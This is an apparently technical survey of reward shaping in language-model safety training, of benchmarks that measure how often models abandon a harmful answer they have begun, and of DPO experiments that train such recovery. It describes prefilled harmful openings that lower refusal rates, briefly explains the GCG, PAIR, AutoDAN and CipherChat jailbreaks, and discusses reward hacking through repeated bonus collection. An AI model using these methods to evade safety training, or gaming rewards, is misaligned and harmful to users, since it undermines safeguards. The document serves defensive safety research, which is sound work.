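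Leaving the end potential at −k/5 creates the preference by changing the objective. This is an easy mistake to make because the repayment looks perverse, giving the model more for ending an answer that contains more harm. A trainer who deletes the repayment may well get a better objective than the flat score. But the theorem no longer applies, so the trainer has to justify the new objective itself, including its effect on harmless requests.

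For text, whether early rewards can move the best stopping point depends only on the end potential. The bicycle can return to the same spot by many routes, but a language model's state contains everything written so far, so only one route leads to it. This means we can write any schedule of token rewards in potential form by setting Φ to the sum of the extra rewards given so far (with γ = 1). We can therefore test any scheme that gives rewards early by adding up the extra rewards over each complete answer to a request. The best stopping point can move if these sums differ between answers, but not if they are equal.

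### Expected harm as a potential

The most informative potential for stopping is Φ = −hₜ, where hₜ is Young's expected harm after t tokens. If the original reward is −Harm(y) at the end, γ = 1 and the end potential is zero, the shaped reward for token t is

hₜ₋₁ − hₜ,

the amount by which the token lowers expected harm. The last token fits the same formula. It receives the original score, −Harm(y), plus the repayment hₜ₋₁, and expected harm after the last token is simply the actual harm. The total comes to h₀ − Harm(y).

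In the small tree of answers from the gradient theory, refusing earns 0.4 and agreeing loses 0.4. After agreeing, writing the script loses another 0.2, while writing a warning about fraud instead earns 0.8. After the script, stopping and continuing both earn 0, because the text is past the harm horizon. If the judge gives a harm score of 0.4 to an answer that stops right after the script, expected harm at that point is 0.94, so stopping earns 0.54 and continuing loses 0.06. The potential therefore rewards a late stop when, and only when, the judge scores it as less harmful than continuing.

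These token rewards are also easier to learn from. Later changes in expected harm average zero, so training can credit each token with only its own reward and still get the right gradient on average. With a single score at the end, each token's credit also includes random variation from everything written after it.

This distinguishes two kinds of process reward. If a judge rates each step by how much it improves the expected final score, the ratings are a form of shaping and don't change the objective. If the judge marks each segment as harmful or harmless and training adds up the marks, the total is a new objective that may rank stopping points differently. The two can look very similar in a training log, where both show a penalty after segment 3 of the phone script. But if segment 3 has already made it certain that the answer will get a flat harmful score, the first kind gives segment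 4 zero reward, while the second penalizes it again.

Estimating hₜ takes a lot of compute. A trainer can let the model finish the answer many times from each point and average the scores, or train a second network to predict the average. Either estimate will be wrong in places, but a wrong potential still leaves the best policy unchanged as long as it is zero at the end of the answer. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) used this property to train a potential on a small model's rough judgements of which of two images was closer to the goal, and found that even inaccurate judgements sped up learning in simulated robot tasks.

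### Where the speed comes from

If shaping doesn't change the goal, it must help by changing how the learner gets there. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora shows that for learners that estimate how good each action is in each state, shaping produces exactly the same updates as starting with estimates raised or lowered by the potential. A good potential therefore helps in the same way as a good initial guess.

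Shaping doesn't change the advantage, which is the quantity policy-gradient methods use. It lowers the value of every action in a state by Φ(s) and lowers the state's average value by the same amount, so the difference between them is unchanged. If a trainer already had perfect estimates of every state's value, shaping would do nothing. It helps when those estimates are poor, as they usually are early in training.

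Invariant shaping changes the logged rewards but has no effect on training in standard GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The shaping rewards for a whole answer add up to −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every answer in the group, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. In the process version of GRPO, shaping shifts each token's credit by an amount that depends on the text so far, which can reduce noise.

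Before a learner's estimates are accurate, shaping can also give it a bias that the optimal policy doesn't have. With a negative potential such as −k/5, another harmful segment reduces the reward by 0.2 now and the learner gets this back only at the end, so a learner that undervalues later rewards will lean towards stopping. A positive potential, such as one for how helpful an unfinished answer is, makes the learner lean towards continuing, because ending the answer removes the potential built up so far. Müller and Kudenko guard against this by capping the potential at 0.9 when the reward for reaching the goal is 1, so that the final step still has a positive reward. These biases fade as the estimates improve, but training may end first.

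### Timing rules that do move the best stopping point

Discounting a final penalty encourages a model to continue a harmful answer, even though it may sound like a way to favour earlier stops. Suppose a harmful answer gets −1 at its last token and training uses γ = 0.99. At the start of the answer, the discounted penalty is −0.82 if the answer ends at token 20 and −0.13 if it ends at token 200. A model that has already written 20 harmful tokens can stop and take the full −1, or write 180 more and face a discounted penalty of only −0.16. Putting a long harmless introduction before the harmful content also reduces the discounted penalty.

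The direction of the effect depends on the sign of the score. Scoring safe and harmful answers 1 and 0 is equivalent to scoring them 0 and −1 if there is no discount. With a discount, the first scale rewards finishing a safe answer quickly, which short refusals do best, while the second gives the model a reason to delay the end of a harmful answer. Chen and colleagues note that RLHF typically uses a γ at or near 1, which avoids most of the problem for short answers. Even at 0.999, a penalty 2,000 tokens away loses about 86% of its value.

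Using different discounts for shaping and training is worse. If the shaping formula uses γ = 0.99 but training adds up rewards without a discount, the intermediate potentials no longer cancel, and each adds −0.01 times its value to the total. If the potential is −1 throughout a harmful passage, the model receives 0.01 for each token in it. A 200-token passage adds about 2, twice the penalty for the harmful answer.

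A small fixed penalty per token encourages the model to stop early, whether or not the answer is harmful. At 0.002 per token, the penalty is 1 for a full answer of 500 tokens and 0.02 for a ten-token refusal. The rate is the same for the phone script as for a good explanation of how to spot phone fraud. The penalty also favours stopping without a word over explaining the refusal. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that the opposite approach, a small bonus per step, can encourage longer runs or delayed endings.

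*Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the same signal can change the objective or leave it alone. The researchers train a network to predict, at each token, the discounted sum of penalties for the tokens still to come, where each token's penalty is 1 − γ. If a trainer adds the penalties themselves to the reward, training favors shorter answers. If the trainer instead uses the prediction as a potential, set to zero at the end-of-text token, each token gets credit for bringing the end closer, but the credits add up to the same total for every answer. Zhang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with either version to future work. They did compare a model that another group had trained with a length penalty against the original model. The penalized model's answers to competition mathematics problems were 15% shorter on average, and its accuracy was 51%, down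 from 60%.

Normalisation can also introduce a penalty or bonus per step. In *DeepSeekMath*, the process version of GRPO subtracts the group's average step reward from every step. If harmful segments get −1, harmless ones get 0 and the average is −0.4, each harmless segment gets +0.4 before rescaling. A model that has just finished the script can then earn more reward by adding closing tips or a long apology.

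**A penalty per harmful token** is closer to what a trainer wants, since it favours an earlier stop only when the text is harmful. But harm doesn't grow with the number of tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 100-token script gets a penalty of 1, while a 40-token version that works just as well gets 0.4. False alarms are also a problem, because a long, careful answer about fraud gives the classifier many chances to flag something harmless. A trainer can avoid the first problem by penalising the increase in the harm of the text so far. These penalties add up to the harm of the finished text, so the model gets a graded score for the whole answer, but earlier.

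Suppose each harmful segment lowers the reward by 0.2, and the model gets a recovery bonus of 0.5 for turning from harmful text to a refusal. Refusing at once earns 0, but writing one harmful segment and then apologising earns 0.3, so the bonus rewards the model for starting with harmful text. If the model can collect the bonus more than once, three rounds of harm and apology earn 0.9. This is the same problem as the bicycle agent that rode in circles to collect its reward repeatedly.

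The safest fix the theorem allows is to subtract 0.5 from the reward when the model enters a harmful passage and add it back when the model leaves. The potential is −0.5 inside the passage and 0 outside. But the potential must also be 0 at the end of the answer, so a model that finishes without recovering gets the 0.5 back too, and the rule creates no preference for recovery. To create one, the trainer has to leave the 0.5 subtracted when the model finishes without recovering, which amounts to changing the final score.

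A small bonus can also work. With a bonus of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.2 per harmful segment, recovering after one segment earns −0.1, recovering after two earns −0.3, and never recovering earns −1. Refusing at once is still best because it earns 0. For this to hold in general, the bonus has to be smaller than the penalty for the least harmful opening that can earn it. A separate reward for refusing at once widens the margin. The limit matters less when the trainer supplies the harmful opening, because the model can't choose to write one to earn the bonus.

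Wang and colleagues tested such heuristic bonuses by having a language model write shaping rewards for agents in small grid worlds, without requiring the potential form. In one task, where the agent must find a key and open a door, shaping raised the success rate from 2.3% to 97.6% after the language model had revised its rewards using the results of trial runs. In an easier version of the task, rewards written in a single attempt lowered success from 99.8% to 85.3%. A common failure was an agent that accumulated bonuses without finishing the task, which Wang and colleagues detect by checking for high shaped reward alongside low success. The same check would suit recovery training. If the total bonus rises while the harm of finished answers doesn't fall, the model is probably circling to collect bonuses.

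### Dividing one score among many tokens

Several methods for language models promise token-level credit without a new objective. The clearest case is Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, whose method applies an existing reward model to every unfinished version of an answer. A token's reward is the change in the score when the token is added:

r̃ₜ = R(x, y₁ … yₜ) − R(x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

RED's rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the request with no answer, R(x, y) − R(x, ∅). The second term is the same for all answers to the request, so without a discount RED passes the test and keeps the guarantee. In effect, the reward model's score for the unfinished answer is the potential. With a discount, the terms don't fully cancel because the formula has no γ, so answers that score well early gain an extra advantage.

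RED would handle the late apology better than a single shared advantage does. If the reward model scores the script at −2 and the script plus apology at −1.8, the apology's tokens get a total of +0.2. If it scores both at −2, they get a total of 0, because RED can only pass on differences that are already in the final score.

The potential is the weak point because trainers fit reward models to complete answers, so the score of a fragment may poorly predict how the answer will end. "Sure, here is a script" might get a mild score as a finished reply, although a full script usually follows. Under the theorem, such errors don't change the optimum, but they can slow learning. Li and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the token rewards and correcting the total at the last token, and RED still did better than a single final reward.

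Their comparisons also show how much the division of the score can matter, even when the optimum is supposed to be the same. On a question-answering task with LLaMA-7B, ordinary training beat the starting model on 91% of questions, as judged by the reward model. Training with RED beat it on 98%. Dividing the score according to the reward model's attention weights beat it on only 74%, which suggests that a bad division can be worse than none.

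The results on safety were more mixed. Li and colleagues used one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and divided both scores among the tokens. The share of safe answers rose by between 0.1 and 7 percentage points in four of five comparisons. In the fifth, it fell from 44% to 37%, while the helpfulness score rose sharply. Even when the optimum is unchanged, a finite training run may balance two goals differently. The tests scored whole answers, so they didn't measure whether RED made models stop earlier.

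S2T-RLHF, which splits a score among sentences and then tokens, is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues measure each sentence's influence by deleting one word at a time and seeing how the reward model's score changes. They then divide the score among the sentences in positive proportions, so every sentence of a badly rated answer gets a negative share, including the apology at the end of the phone script. RED can give some tokens a positive reward and others a negative one within the same answer, but S2T-RLHF can only vary the size of each share.

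In theory, the shares add up to the original score, so without a discount S2T-RLHF passes the test. In practice, Chen and colleagues don't use the shares as rewards. They multiply the advantage of the whole answer by a weight for each token, limit how extreme the weight can be, and blend the result with the original advantage. The equal totals then no longer guarantee that the method passes. Suppose stopping and continuing after segment 3 lead to the same score, and both answers have an advantage of −0.5. If the token that begins the stop has a weight of 2 and the token that continues has a weight of 0.5, training pushes the first down by 1 and the second by 0.25. The model drifts towards continuing even though the scores are equal. The weights could just as easily favour stopping. Limiting them reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

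DPO has a closer connection to the theorem, which the 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues worked out. Let V(s) be the best result the model can expect from state s, counting both the score and the KL penalty. For the best policy,

β log[π(aₜ|sₜ)/π₀(aₜ|sₜ)] = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

The right-hand side is a token reward shaped with the potential V, which is zero once the answer has ended. Its sum over the answer is the whole score minus V(s₀). V(s₀) depends only on the request, so it cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same request. Li and colleagues conclude that DPO can represent any division of the score among tokens, because its loss depends only on the sums.

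If every pair compares an immediate refusal with a complete script, the labels don't indicate whether stopping after segment 2 is better than stopping after segment 4. The model may still come to favour one of them through generalisation. To teach the preference directly, a trainer needs pairs of answers that stop after different segments.

### When the potential changes during training

The theorem assumes a fixed potential, but a learned potential often changes. Expected harm changes whenever the model does. As refusals become more common after an agreeable opening, hₜ at that point falls. Müller and Kudenko, citing a 2012 result, state that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes, and they keep updating theirs throughout training. Zhang and colleagues say that the guarantee no longer applies directly and recommend training the potential first and then freezing it.

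The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the potentials still cancel as long as each state's potential has the same value in both places it appears. Language-model training can easily meet that condition if the trainer samples a batch of answers, computes all their shaped rewards with one version of the potential, and updates the potential only after updating the model. Within the batch, the extra rewards for each answer to the same request still add up to −Φ(s₀).

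When an update changes the potential, shaped rewards from different batches are no longer comparable. For example, if the potential of the request rises from −0.4 to −0.1, the shaped total of every new answer drops by 0.3, even though no answer has become worse. A network that estimates values from past rewards is then out of date. Stored answers also carry the old shaped rewards, which is why Müller and Kudenko recompute the rewards in their store after each update. GRPO's standard version avoids the problem by comparing only answers from the same group, but it also gains nothing from shaping.

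Recovery training adds another problem if a trainer supplies several harmful openings for the same request. Each opening is a different starting state with its own potential, so answers receive the same shift only if they continue from the same opening. With Φ = −hₜ, an opening with an expected harm of 0.9 adds 0.9 to the total of every answer that follows it, and an opening with an expected harm of 0.3 adds 0.3. Putting both in one group would raise continuations of the worse opening by 0.6 relative to the others, whatever the model wrote.

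## Measurements: how often models stop once a harmful answer has begun

Neither gradient theory nor shaping theory predicts how often trained models stop partway through a harmful answer. This is hard to measure because a model with decent safety training rarely starts one, so testers have few chances to see it stop. Most studies therefore supply the opening, usually the first part of a harmful answer that another model wrote.

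### Shallow alignment

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "shallow alignment". The researchers compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models, which had been trained only to predict text. They used a version of GPT-3.5 without working safeguards to generate harmful answers to 330 requests. They then ran each safety-trained model and its base model on these answers and measured the KL divergence between their next-token predictions at every position.

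The trained model's next-token predictions diverged from its base model's much more over the first few tokens than later. Far into a harmful answer, the two models' predictions were similar.

The trained Llama model began its responses to 96% of the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the base model had to continue from "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%. The base model could already complete a refusal once it was started, so training could produce a good safety score by changing a few early tokens.

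Harmful openings made the trained model more likely to give harmful answers. Without one, it gave none to these requests. With the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied, it gave harmful answers 42% of the time, rising to 52% after 10 tokens, 56% after 20 and 57% after 40. These results are usually, and rightly, cited as evidence of weakness, but the rate also levels off as the opening gets longer. After 40 tokens, 43% of the answers were still not harmful, although some of those may have been vague or off the point rather than refusals.

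Qi and colleagues blamed the training data. People who write example answers don't naturally begin to comply and then refuse. And in reinforcement learning, as in the small tree of answers, a model that has learned to refuse at once rarely writes the harmful beginnings that could be penalized.

### Recovery from borrowed text

*Course-Correction* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses a benchmark called C2-Eval to measure directly how often models turn away from a harmful answer they have begun, which a count of harmful answers doesn't show. The benchmark has 500 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer of more than 80 tokens. The tested model continues from the first 10 tokens of that answer, then from the first 20, and so on up to 80. For each opening, it writes 20 continuations of at most 32 tokens, and GPT-4o judges whether each one turns away from the harm.

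| Model | Recovery after 10 tokens | Average over all eight lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 96% |
| Phi-3 Small 7B | 95% | 89% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85% | 85% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 67% | 62% |
| ChatGLM4 9B | 56% | 39% |
| Zephyr 7B | 31% | 21% |
| Qwen2 72B | 17% | 18% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16% | 15% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 21% | 10% |

The two figures for Llama 3 imply that it recovered most of the time at every length tested. Even if it recovered every time at six of the other seven lengths, its rate at the seventh must have been at least 74% to produce that average.

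Model size doesn't predict recovery. Within the Qwen2 family, the 7-billion-parameter model recovered 85% of the time, while the 72-billion-parameter model did so 18% of the time. Something in each model's training probably matters more, but the benchmark can't identify what it is.

The bottom of the table is less informative than it looks. When Xu and colleagues checked GPT-4o against human judgements on 100 samples, it reported a recovery in about 15% of the cases without one and missed about 15% of the real ones. At those error rates, a model that never recovered would still score about 15%. The last four models may therefore hardly recover at all. (The rates can't be the same for every model, because they would also cap the score at about 85%, and Llama 3 got 96%.)

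The score also counts some recoveries that come too late to help. In one example, Llama 2 Chat explains how to steal petrol from a car and then adds that stealing it is illegal. This resembles the late apology in the phone-script example, and the main score counts it as a success if it arrives within 32 tokens.

For Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna, recovery first fell as the openings got longer and then rose again. To investigate, Xu and colleagues let both models write up to 256 tokens. Both then recovered more often, and longer openings tended to raise the rate. The researchers also applied a stricter test, using GPT-4o to judge whether the correction came before the harmful response was complete. The share of recoveries that passed fell almost steadily as the openings got longer, and Vicuna was more prone to delay than Llama 2 Chat. More harmful text may make it easier for these models to recognise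 what they are writing, but by then less of the harmful answer is left to withhold.

Llama 2 Chat also recovered more often on serious requests, such as those involving violence or cybercrime, than on milder ones such as insults, a difference that an average over all requests does not show.

The tests in *Any-Depth Alignment* gave far lower rates than C2-Eval. Across a range of open models, refusals fell from nearly 100% to below 10% once the harmful opening was 25 tokens long. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens and between 0 and 15% with openings of up to 2,500 tokens.

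Some of the gap comes from the tests themselves. C2-Eval took its harmful answers from Llama models, so its openings resemble Llama's writing, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the bias grows for models that write differently. The harmful answers in *Any-Depth Alignment* came from a GPT model that the researchers had trained to comply, and averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The researchers also searched the next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases. This search would miss a model that changes the subject or gives a warning in unusual words.

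Three groups tested Llama 2 7B Chat, and their results show how much the test design matters. Xu and colleagues counted it as recovering 62% of the time. In Qi and colleagues' test, 44% of its answers were not harmful after 20 tokens. In Lyu and colleagues' test, about 25% were not harmful after 25 tokens. Models can reasonably be compared within one of these tests, but a single rate is weak evidence of how a model would behave elsewhere.

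### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model has an extra chance to recover, since it can reason towards a harmful answer and still write a safe one. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They took the first 200 words of a weakly aligned 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning about each of 313 harmful requests, and had four larger models from the same DeepSeek series continue from there.

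Across the four models, the average share of safe final answers fell from 58% to 37%. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, had the largest drop, from 72% to 35%. Good reasoning at the start also made answers safer. When the 32-billion-parameter model supplied the opening words, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers rose from 14% to 51%.

As a control in the same experiment, each of the two donor models also continued from its own saved reasoning, and its safety changed by only about two percentage points. Interrupting and restarting a model therefore has little effect on its safety by itself.

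Continuing from another model's words might affect how often a model answers safely. Qwen3-4B, from a different family, gave safe answers 95% of the time on its own, 77% after the unsafe donor's reasoning and 84% after the safer donor's. The drop to 84% is hard to interpret because the safer donor gave safe answers only 72% of the time. Qwen3-4B may have followed worse reasoning than its own, or it may have performed worse because the style was unfamiliar.

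*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether models notice unhelpful reasoning and whether they recover from it, mostly with harmless mathematics, science and coding questions. Large models were nearly perfect at saying whether a piece of reasoning addressed a different question. But when the researchers put the same irrelevant reasoning at the start of the models' own reasoning, accuracy fell sharply, by 92% in the worst case.

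Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of a 70-billion-parameter model after short irrelevant openings. In 28 of them, the model carried on with the wrong subject. It checked its work at least once in 29 of the 30, but it checked only the details of the irrelevant reasoning, never whether it was solving the right problem. Smaller models did better, and the smallest scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Together with the results from C2-Eval and from Peng and colleagues, this is a reason to doubt that recovery improves automatically as models grow.

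*Any-Depth Alignment* found a similar gap between recognizing harmful text and acting on it. Once the researchers reinserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity whether the answer so far was harmful, with over 99.5% accuracy. The researchers trained the classifier to find this information, so its accuracy alone doesn't prove that the model can use it. But reinserting the marker also brought Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate back to at least 90% at every length tested, so that model, at least, could still refuse after thousands of harmful tokens.

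In all of these tests, someone other than the model chose the opening. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, instead let four open models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, Olmo 3 7B and gpt-oss-20B) write their own reasoning about 1,000 harmful requests. An automated moderation tool scored how harmful the reasoning and the final answer were.

For all four models, most of the reasoning stayed in the least harmful of five bands. When the reasoning became more harmful, the answer tended to as well. Kim and Kumar conclude that these models can't explore a harmful line of thought and then return to a safe answer.

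The data could show a link between harmful reasoning and harmful answers even if the model recovers well whenever it recognizes that a request is harmful. A model is most likely to reason harmfully when it fails to recognize the harm, and the same failure would make its answer harmful too. Borrowed reasoning avoids this problem because the tester chooses which requests start with harmful reasoning.

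### Can gradient theory account for the recoveries?

Taken strictly, Young's zero-gradient theorem implies that safety training adds no ability to recover once an answer is past the harm horizon. Llama 3's 96% figure is in some tension with that implication but does not refute it.

Many of the openings may stop short of the horizon. The first 10 to 80 tokens of a harmful answer may contain an agreement and some background, like segments 1 and 2 of the phone script. Ordinary safety training can still teach the model to turn back there. This would also explain why models recover in time less often as openings get longer. It can't easily explain why Llama 3 recovers so much more often than Zephyr from the same openings, unless their training used very different scores.

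The base model might also recover without any safety training, because plenty of ordinary text describes a crime and then adds a warning. Young lists this among the theory's limitations. Vicuna provides a rough check for Llama 2, since it started from the same base model as Llama 2 Chat and learned from shared chatbot conversations, apparently without specific safety data. Vicuna scored 15%, about what the judge's false alarms alone would produce, while Llama 2 Chat scored 62%. Safety training probably accounts for much of that difference, though Vicuna's own training may have made it more compliant than the base model.

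If safety training is responsible, it could have worked in two ways. Training models to refuse at the first token may also have made them more likely to refuse at later ones, because the same parameters produce every token. Or developers may have trained directly on answers that turn from harm to refusal, in which case the result is consistent with Young's theory. Developers often keep their safety training private, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

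Young's proposed test, measuring KL divergence and recovery together at late positions, could help to narrow this down. The possible results would mean different things:

| | Late KL near zero | Late KL clearly above zero |
|---|---|---|
| **Recovery no better than the base model's** | Training left late tokens alone, as Young's simpler version predicts | Training changed late tokens in ways unrelated to safety, as the version with shared parameters predicts |
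| **Recovery better than the base model's** | The model has a small extra chance to recover at each of many tokens | Training taught late recovery, directly or by spillover |

The bottom-left result is possible because a small chance of refusal at each token adds up over many tokens. Suppose the base model has a 0.1% chance of turning to a refusal at each token and the trained model has a 2% chance. Over 32 tokens, the length of a C2-Eval continuation, the base model recovers about 3% of the time and the trained model about 48%. Yet the change adds only about 0.04 to the KL divergence at each token. If the trained model instead had a 48% chance of refusing at a single token, the divergence there would be about 2.6. The low late divergence that Qi and colleagues measured is therefore compatible with frequent recovery. Young's test should count recoveries over a stretch of text as well as at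 the next token.

Qi and colleagues came close to running this test. They measured KL divergence and harmful continuations on the same texts, but they didn't report how often the base model continued harmfully from the same openings. They also retrained Llama 2 on a set of answers, some of which switched from harm to refusal partway through. The divergence late in the answers rose as harmful continuations after 40 tokens fell from 57% to 4.5%, so in that case the two measures changed together.

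High KL divergence from the base model at late tokens doesn't necessarily show that a model can abandon a harmful answer. *FalseReject* (2025) measured this divergence in models trained to stop refusing harmless requests that merely look dangerous. On such requests, it stayed high well beyond the first five tokens. The paper calls this deeper alignment, but the models may have diverged because they had learned to give fuller, more careful answers, whether or not they could abandon a harmful one.

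A convincing version of Young's test would also have to locate the harm horizon, the point after which the choice of next token no longer affects the expected harm. A tester could find it by estimating the expected harm at successive points in the answer. Otherwise, a high recovery rate might only mean that the opening was too short to reach it.

### Openings the model wrote itself

When a tester supplies the opening of a harmful answer, the test may leave out what would have led the model to begin one. In ordinary use, a model gets halfway through a phone script because the request misled it or because it failed to detect the harm, and that cause is usually still present a hundred tokens later. Without it, the model may recover more easily than it would in practice. Recovery may also be harder if the supplied text commits the model to a style of answer it would never have produced.

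*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) suggests how much this could matter, though it studied off-topic text rather than harmful text. The researchers altered the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B so that it drifted off topic, then gave the first 500 to 2,000 characters of its output to the unaltered model as the start of an answer. The unaltered model corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% while the alteration was active. Its corrections also succeeded about 95% of the time instead of about 50%. Removing the cause of the mistake therefore made recovery several times more common, even though the model had written the text itself.

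Xu and colleagues suggest collecting harmful answers from each tested model by first getting past its safeguards, but they decided against it to keep C2-Eval a fixed set that anyone can use. This method would avoid the problem of unfamiliar style, but it would also select requests on which the model's safety training had already failed. The original cause of the harmful answer would still be present only if the tester kept the prompt that got past the safeguards. Yang and colleagues considered studying the mistakes that reasoning models make unprompted, but used supplied text instead because such mistakes are hard to find and even to define.

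The most direct measurement would be to sample a very large number of ordinary answers to harmful requests and record where each harmful one stops. If a model starts to comply once in a thousand attempts, a million samples would give about a thousand answers that begin harmfully. This would be expensive but feasible for a developer. It would be worth doing on current models, because all the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier.

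## Preference experiments: ranking an earlier stop above a later one

Outsiders usually can't tell which part of a model's training taught it to abandon a harmful answer, but they can train an existing model further on known data. Xu and colleagues did this with C2-Syn, a set of 750,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer always turns away from harm sooner.

### Six answers to each request

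Xu and colleagues sampled 50,000 requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of requests and answers for safety training. Each request contained "how" or "what" and had an unsafe answer of more than 80 tokens. They cut each unsafe answer at punctuation marks about one, two, three and four fifths of the way through. After each cut they added a phrase such as "However, I cannot provide", picked at random from a list of 16, and had Llama 2 Chat 7B write the rest. The same model also wrote an ordinary refusal to each request.

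Each request has six answers, which form 15 pairs. The full refusal ranks first, followed by the stops after one, two, three and four fifths, and then the complete harmful answer. The position of the cut determines the rank, so nobody had to judge the pairs.

Three of the researchers checked 200 of the constructed stops and accepted 98% as real corrections. In one rejected stop, the phrase "But I must emphasize that" led into more advice instead of a refusal. The team then used DPO to train Llama 2 Chat 7B and Qwen2 7B on all the pairs.

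### Where the two answers part

Call the complete harmful answer h, its first i fifths hᵢ, and the correction that follows them cᵢ. Suppose the better answer in a pair stops after hᵢ and the worse one stops later or not at all. Both begin with hᵢ, so the terms for hᵢ cancel, as they did for the two phone scripts that shared their first two segments. The DPO loss becomes

L = −log σ( β log[π(cᵢ|x,hᵢ)/π₀(cᵢ|x,hᵢ)] − β log[π(d|x,hᵢ)/π₀(d|x,hᵢ)] ),

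where d is everything the worse answer contains after hᵢ. Lowering this loss makes the correction more probable relative to d, given that the model has already written hᵢ. A flat harmful-or-harmless score can't supply that preference once the text is past the harm horizon.

Ten of the 15 pairs work this way. Six compare two stops, and four compare a stop with the complete harmful answer. The other five compare the full refusal with everything else. Those answers share no opening, so these pairs teach the model to refuse at once. (The cancellation applies only to the loss. Through the shared parameters, training can still change how probable the opening is.)

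The answer with a correction after four fifths is the better one in only one pair, where it is compared with the complete harmful answer, and the worse one in four pairs.

| Where the model turns away | Pairs in which this is the better answer | Pairs in which this is the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 0 |
| After one fifth | 4 | 1 |
| After two fifths | 3 | 2 |
| After three fifths | 2 | 3 |
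| After four fifths | 1 | 4 |

When training begins, every pair has the same weight. DPO therefore raises the probability of the words in early corrections and lowers the probability of the words in late ones, along with the harmful text at every position. In principle it can still satisfy the whole ranking, since a late stop can become less probable than an early stop while becoming more probable relative to the complete answer. But after a short training run, a model that has written most of a phone script might be little more likely to stop than before.

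### More recovery, but not necessarily earlier

Xu and colleagues measured recovery with C2-Eval, their benchmark of supplied openings 10 to 80 tokens long. They also tried four jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing a model's safety training. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the request, PAIR uses another model to rewrite the request, AutoDAN evolves elaborate cover stories, and CipherChat holds the conversation in cipher.

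| | Llama 2 Chat 7B, before → after | Qwen2 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery after 10 tokens | 66.6% → 90.9% | 85.4% → 89.4% |
| Recovery, average of eight lengths | 61.6% → 83.5% | 85.5% → 86.9% |
| GCG success | 71.0% → 38.6% | 66.7% → 46.0% |
| PAIR success | 10% → 8% | 26% → 25% |
| AutoDAN success | 54% → 52% | 98% → 97% |
| CipherChat success | 75% → 50% | 50% → 25% |

Llama 2 improved by about as much on average as it did after 10 tokens, so the feared harm to late corrections doesn't seem to have occurred, at least up to 80 tokens. Qwen2 gained little, perhaps because it already scored 85% and the GPT-4o judge misses some real recoveries, which left little room to improve. The benchmark also somewhat favours this training because its requests and harmful answers come from the same filtered pool as the training data, so the trained models had seen many harmful answers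 in the same style.

Rates dropped in all eight jailbreak comparisons, but only the GCG results are convincing. PAIR and AutoDAN hardly changed, and all four CipherChat rates are multiples of 25%, as we'd expect from a test with very few requests.

The researchers also added up the probabilities Llama 2 gave, directly after a harmful opening, to eight next words that tend to signal a refusal, including "sorry", "cannot" and "however". They averaged this total over 20 requests. After training, it was higher for openings of every length, especially those longer than 30 tokens. The researchers call these words weak indicators, and the list leaves out "but", which begins nine of their 16 phrases.

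General ability held up fairly well. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 2 rose from 42.9% to 43.6% and Qwen2 stayed at about 70%. Xu and colleagues report declines of less than 1%, but two were somewhat larger. Llama 2 fell from 23.0% to 21.8% on school mathematics problems, and Qwen2 fell from 8.41 to 7.95 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Scores didn't fall consistently, since Llama 2 rose from 6.27 to 6.93 on MT-Bench.

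None of these results shows that the models stop sooner. C2-Eval counts some late corrections as recoveries, and the researchers reported results from their stricter timeliness test only for models without the new training.

It is also unclear which pairs taught the models to stop partway through an answer. In the printed examples, the trained Llama 2 followed an agreeable opening with "I cannot fulfill your request", and the trained Qwen2 broke off mid-sentence with "Sorry, but I can't assist with that". Neither refusal starts like the 16 phrases in the training data, which all begin with "But I" or "However, I". The models seem to have moved their usual first-token refusals to the middle of an answer, which they could have learned partly from the five pairs with a full refusal. Two hand-picked examples are too few to settle this. Training on the other ten pairs alone could answer the question,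 but Xu and colleagues report results only for all 15 together.

### What the ranking leaves out

A preference pair records which of two answers is better, but not by how much. In the phone-script example, a model that stops after the agreeable opening has given away almost nothing, and the same is true if it stops one segment later, after the background on fraud. If it continues for one more segment, it gives away the words of the call. The ranking treats both delays as equally bad.

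DPO doesn't by itself account for how far apart the two stops are. It weights each pair's gradient in proportion to σ(−m), where m is the difference inside the loss. This weight starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.007 when m reaches 5. Xu and colleagues used β = 1, so m reaches 5 once training has made the better answer about 150 times more probable relative to the worse one. That is a small change for answers of a hundred tokens or more, and the weight falls the same way for a trivial pair as for an important one. A trainer could require a larger m when the later stop reveals more, but someone would then have to score the harm at each stop.

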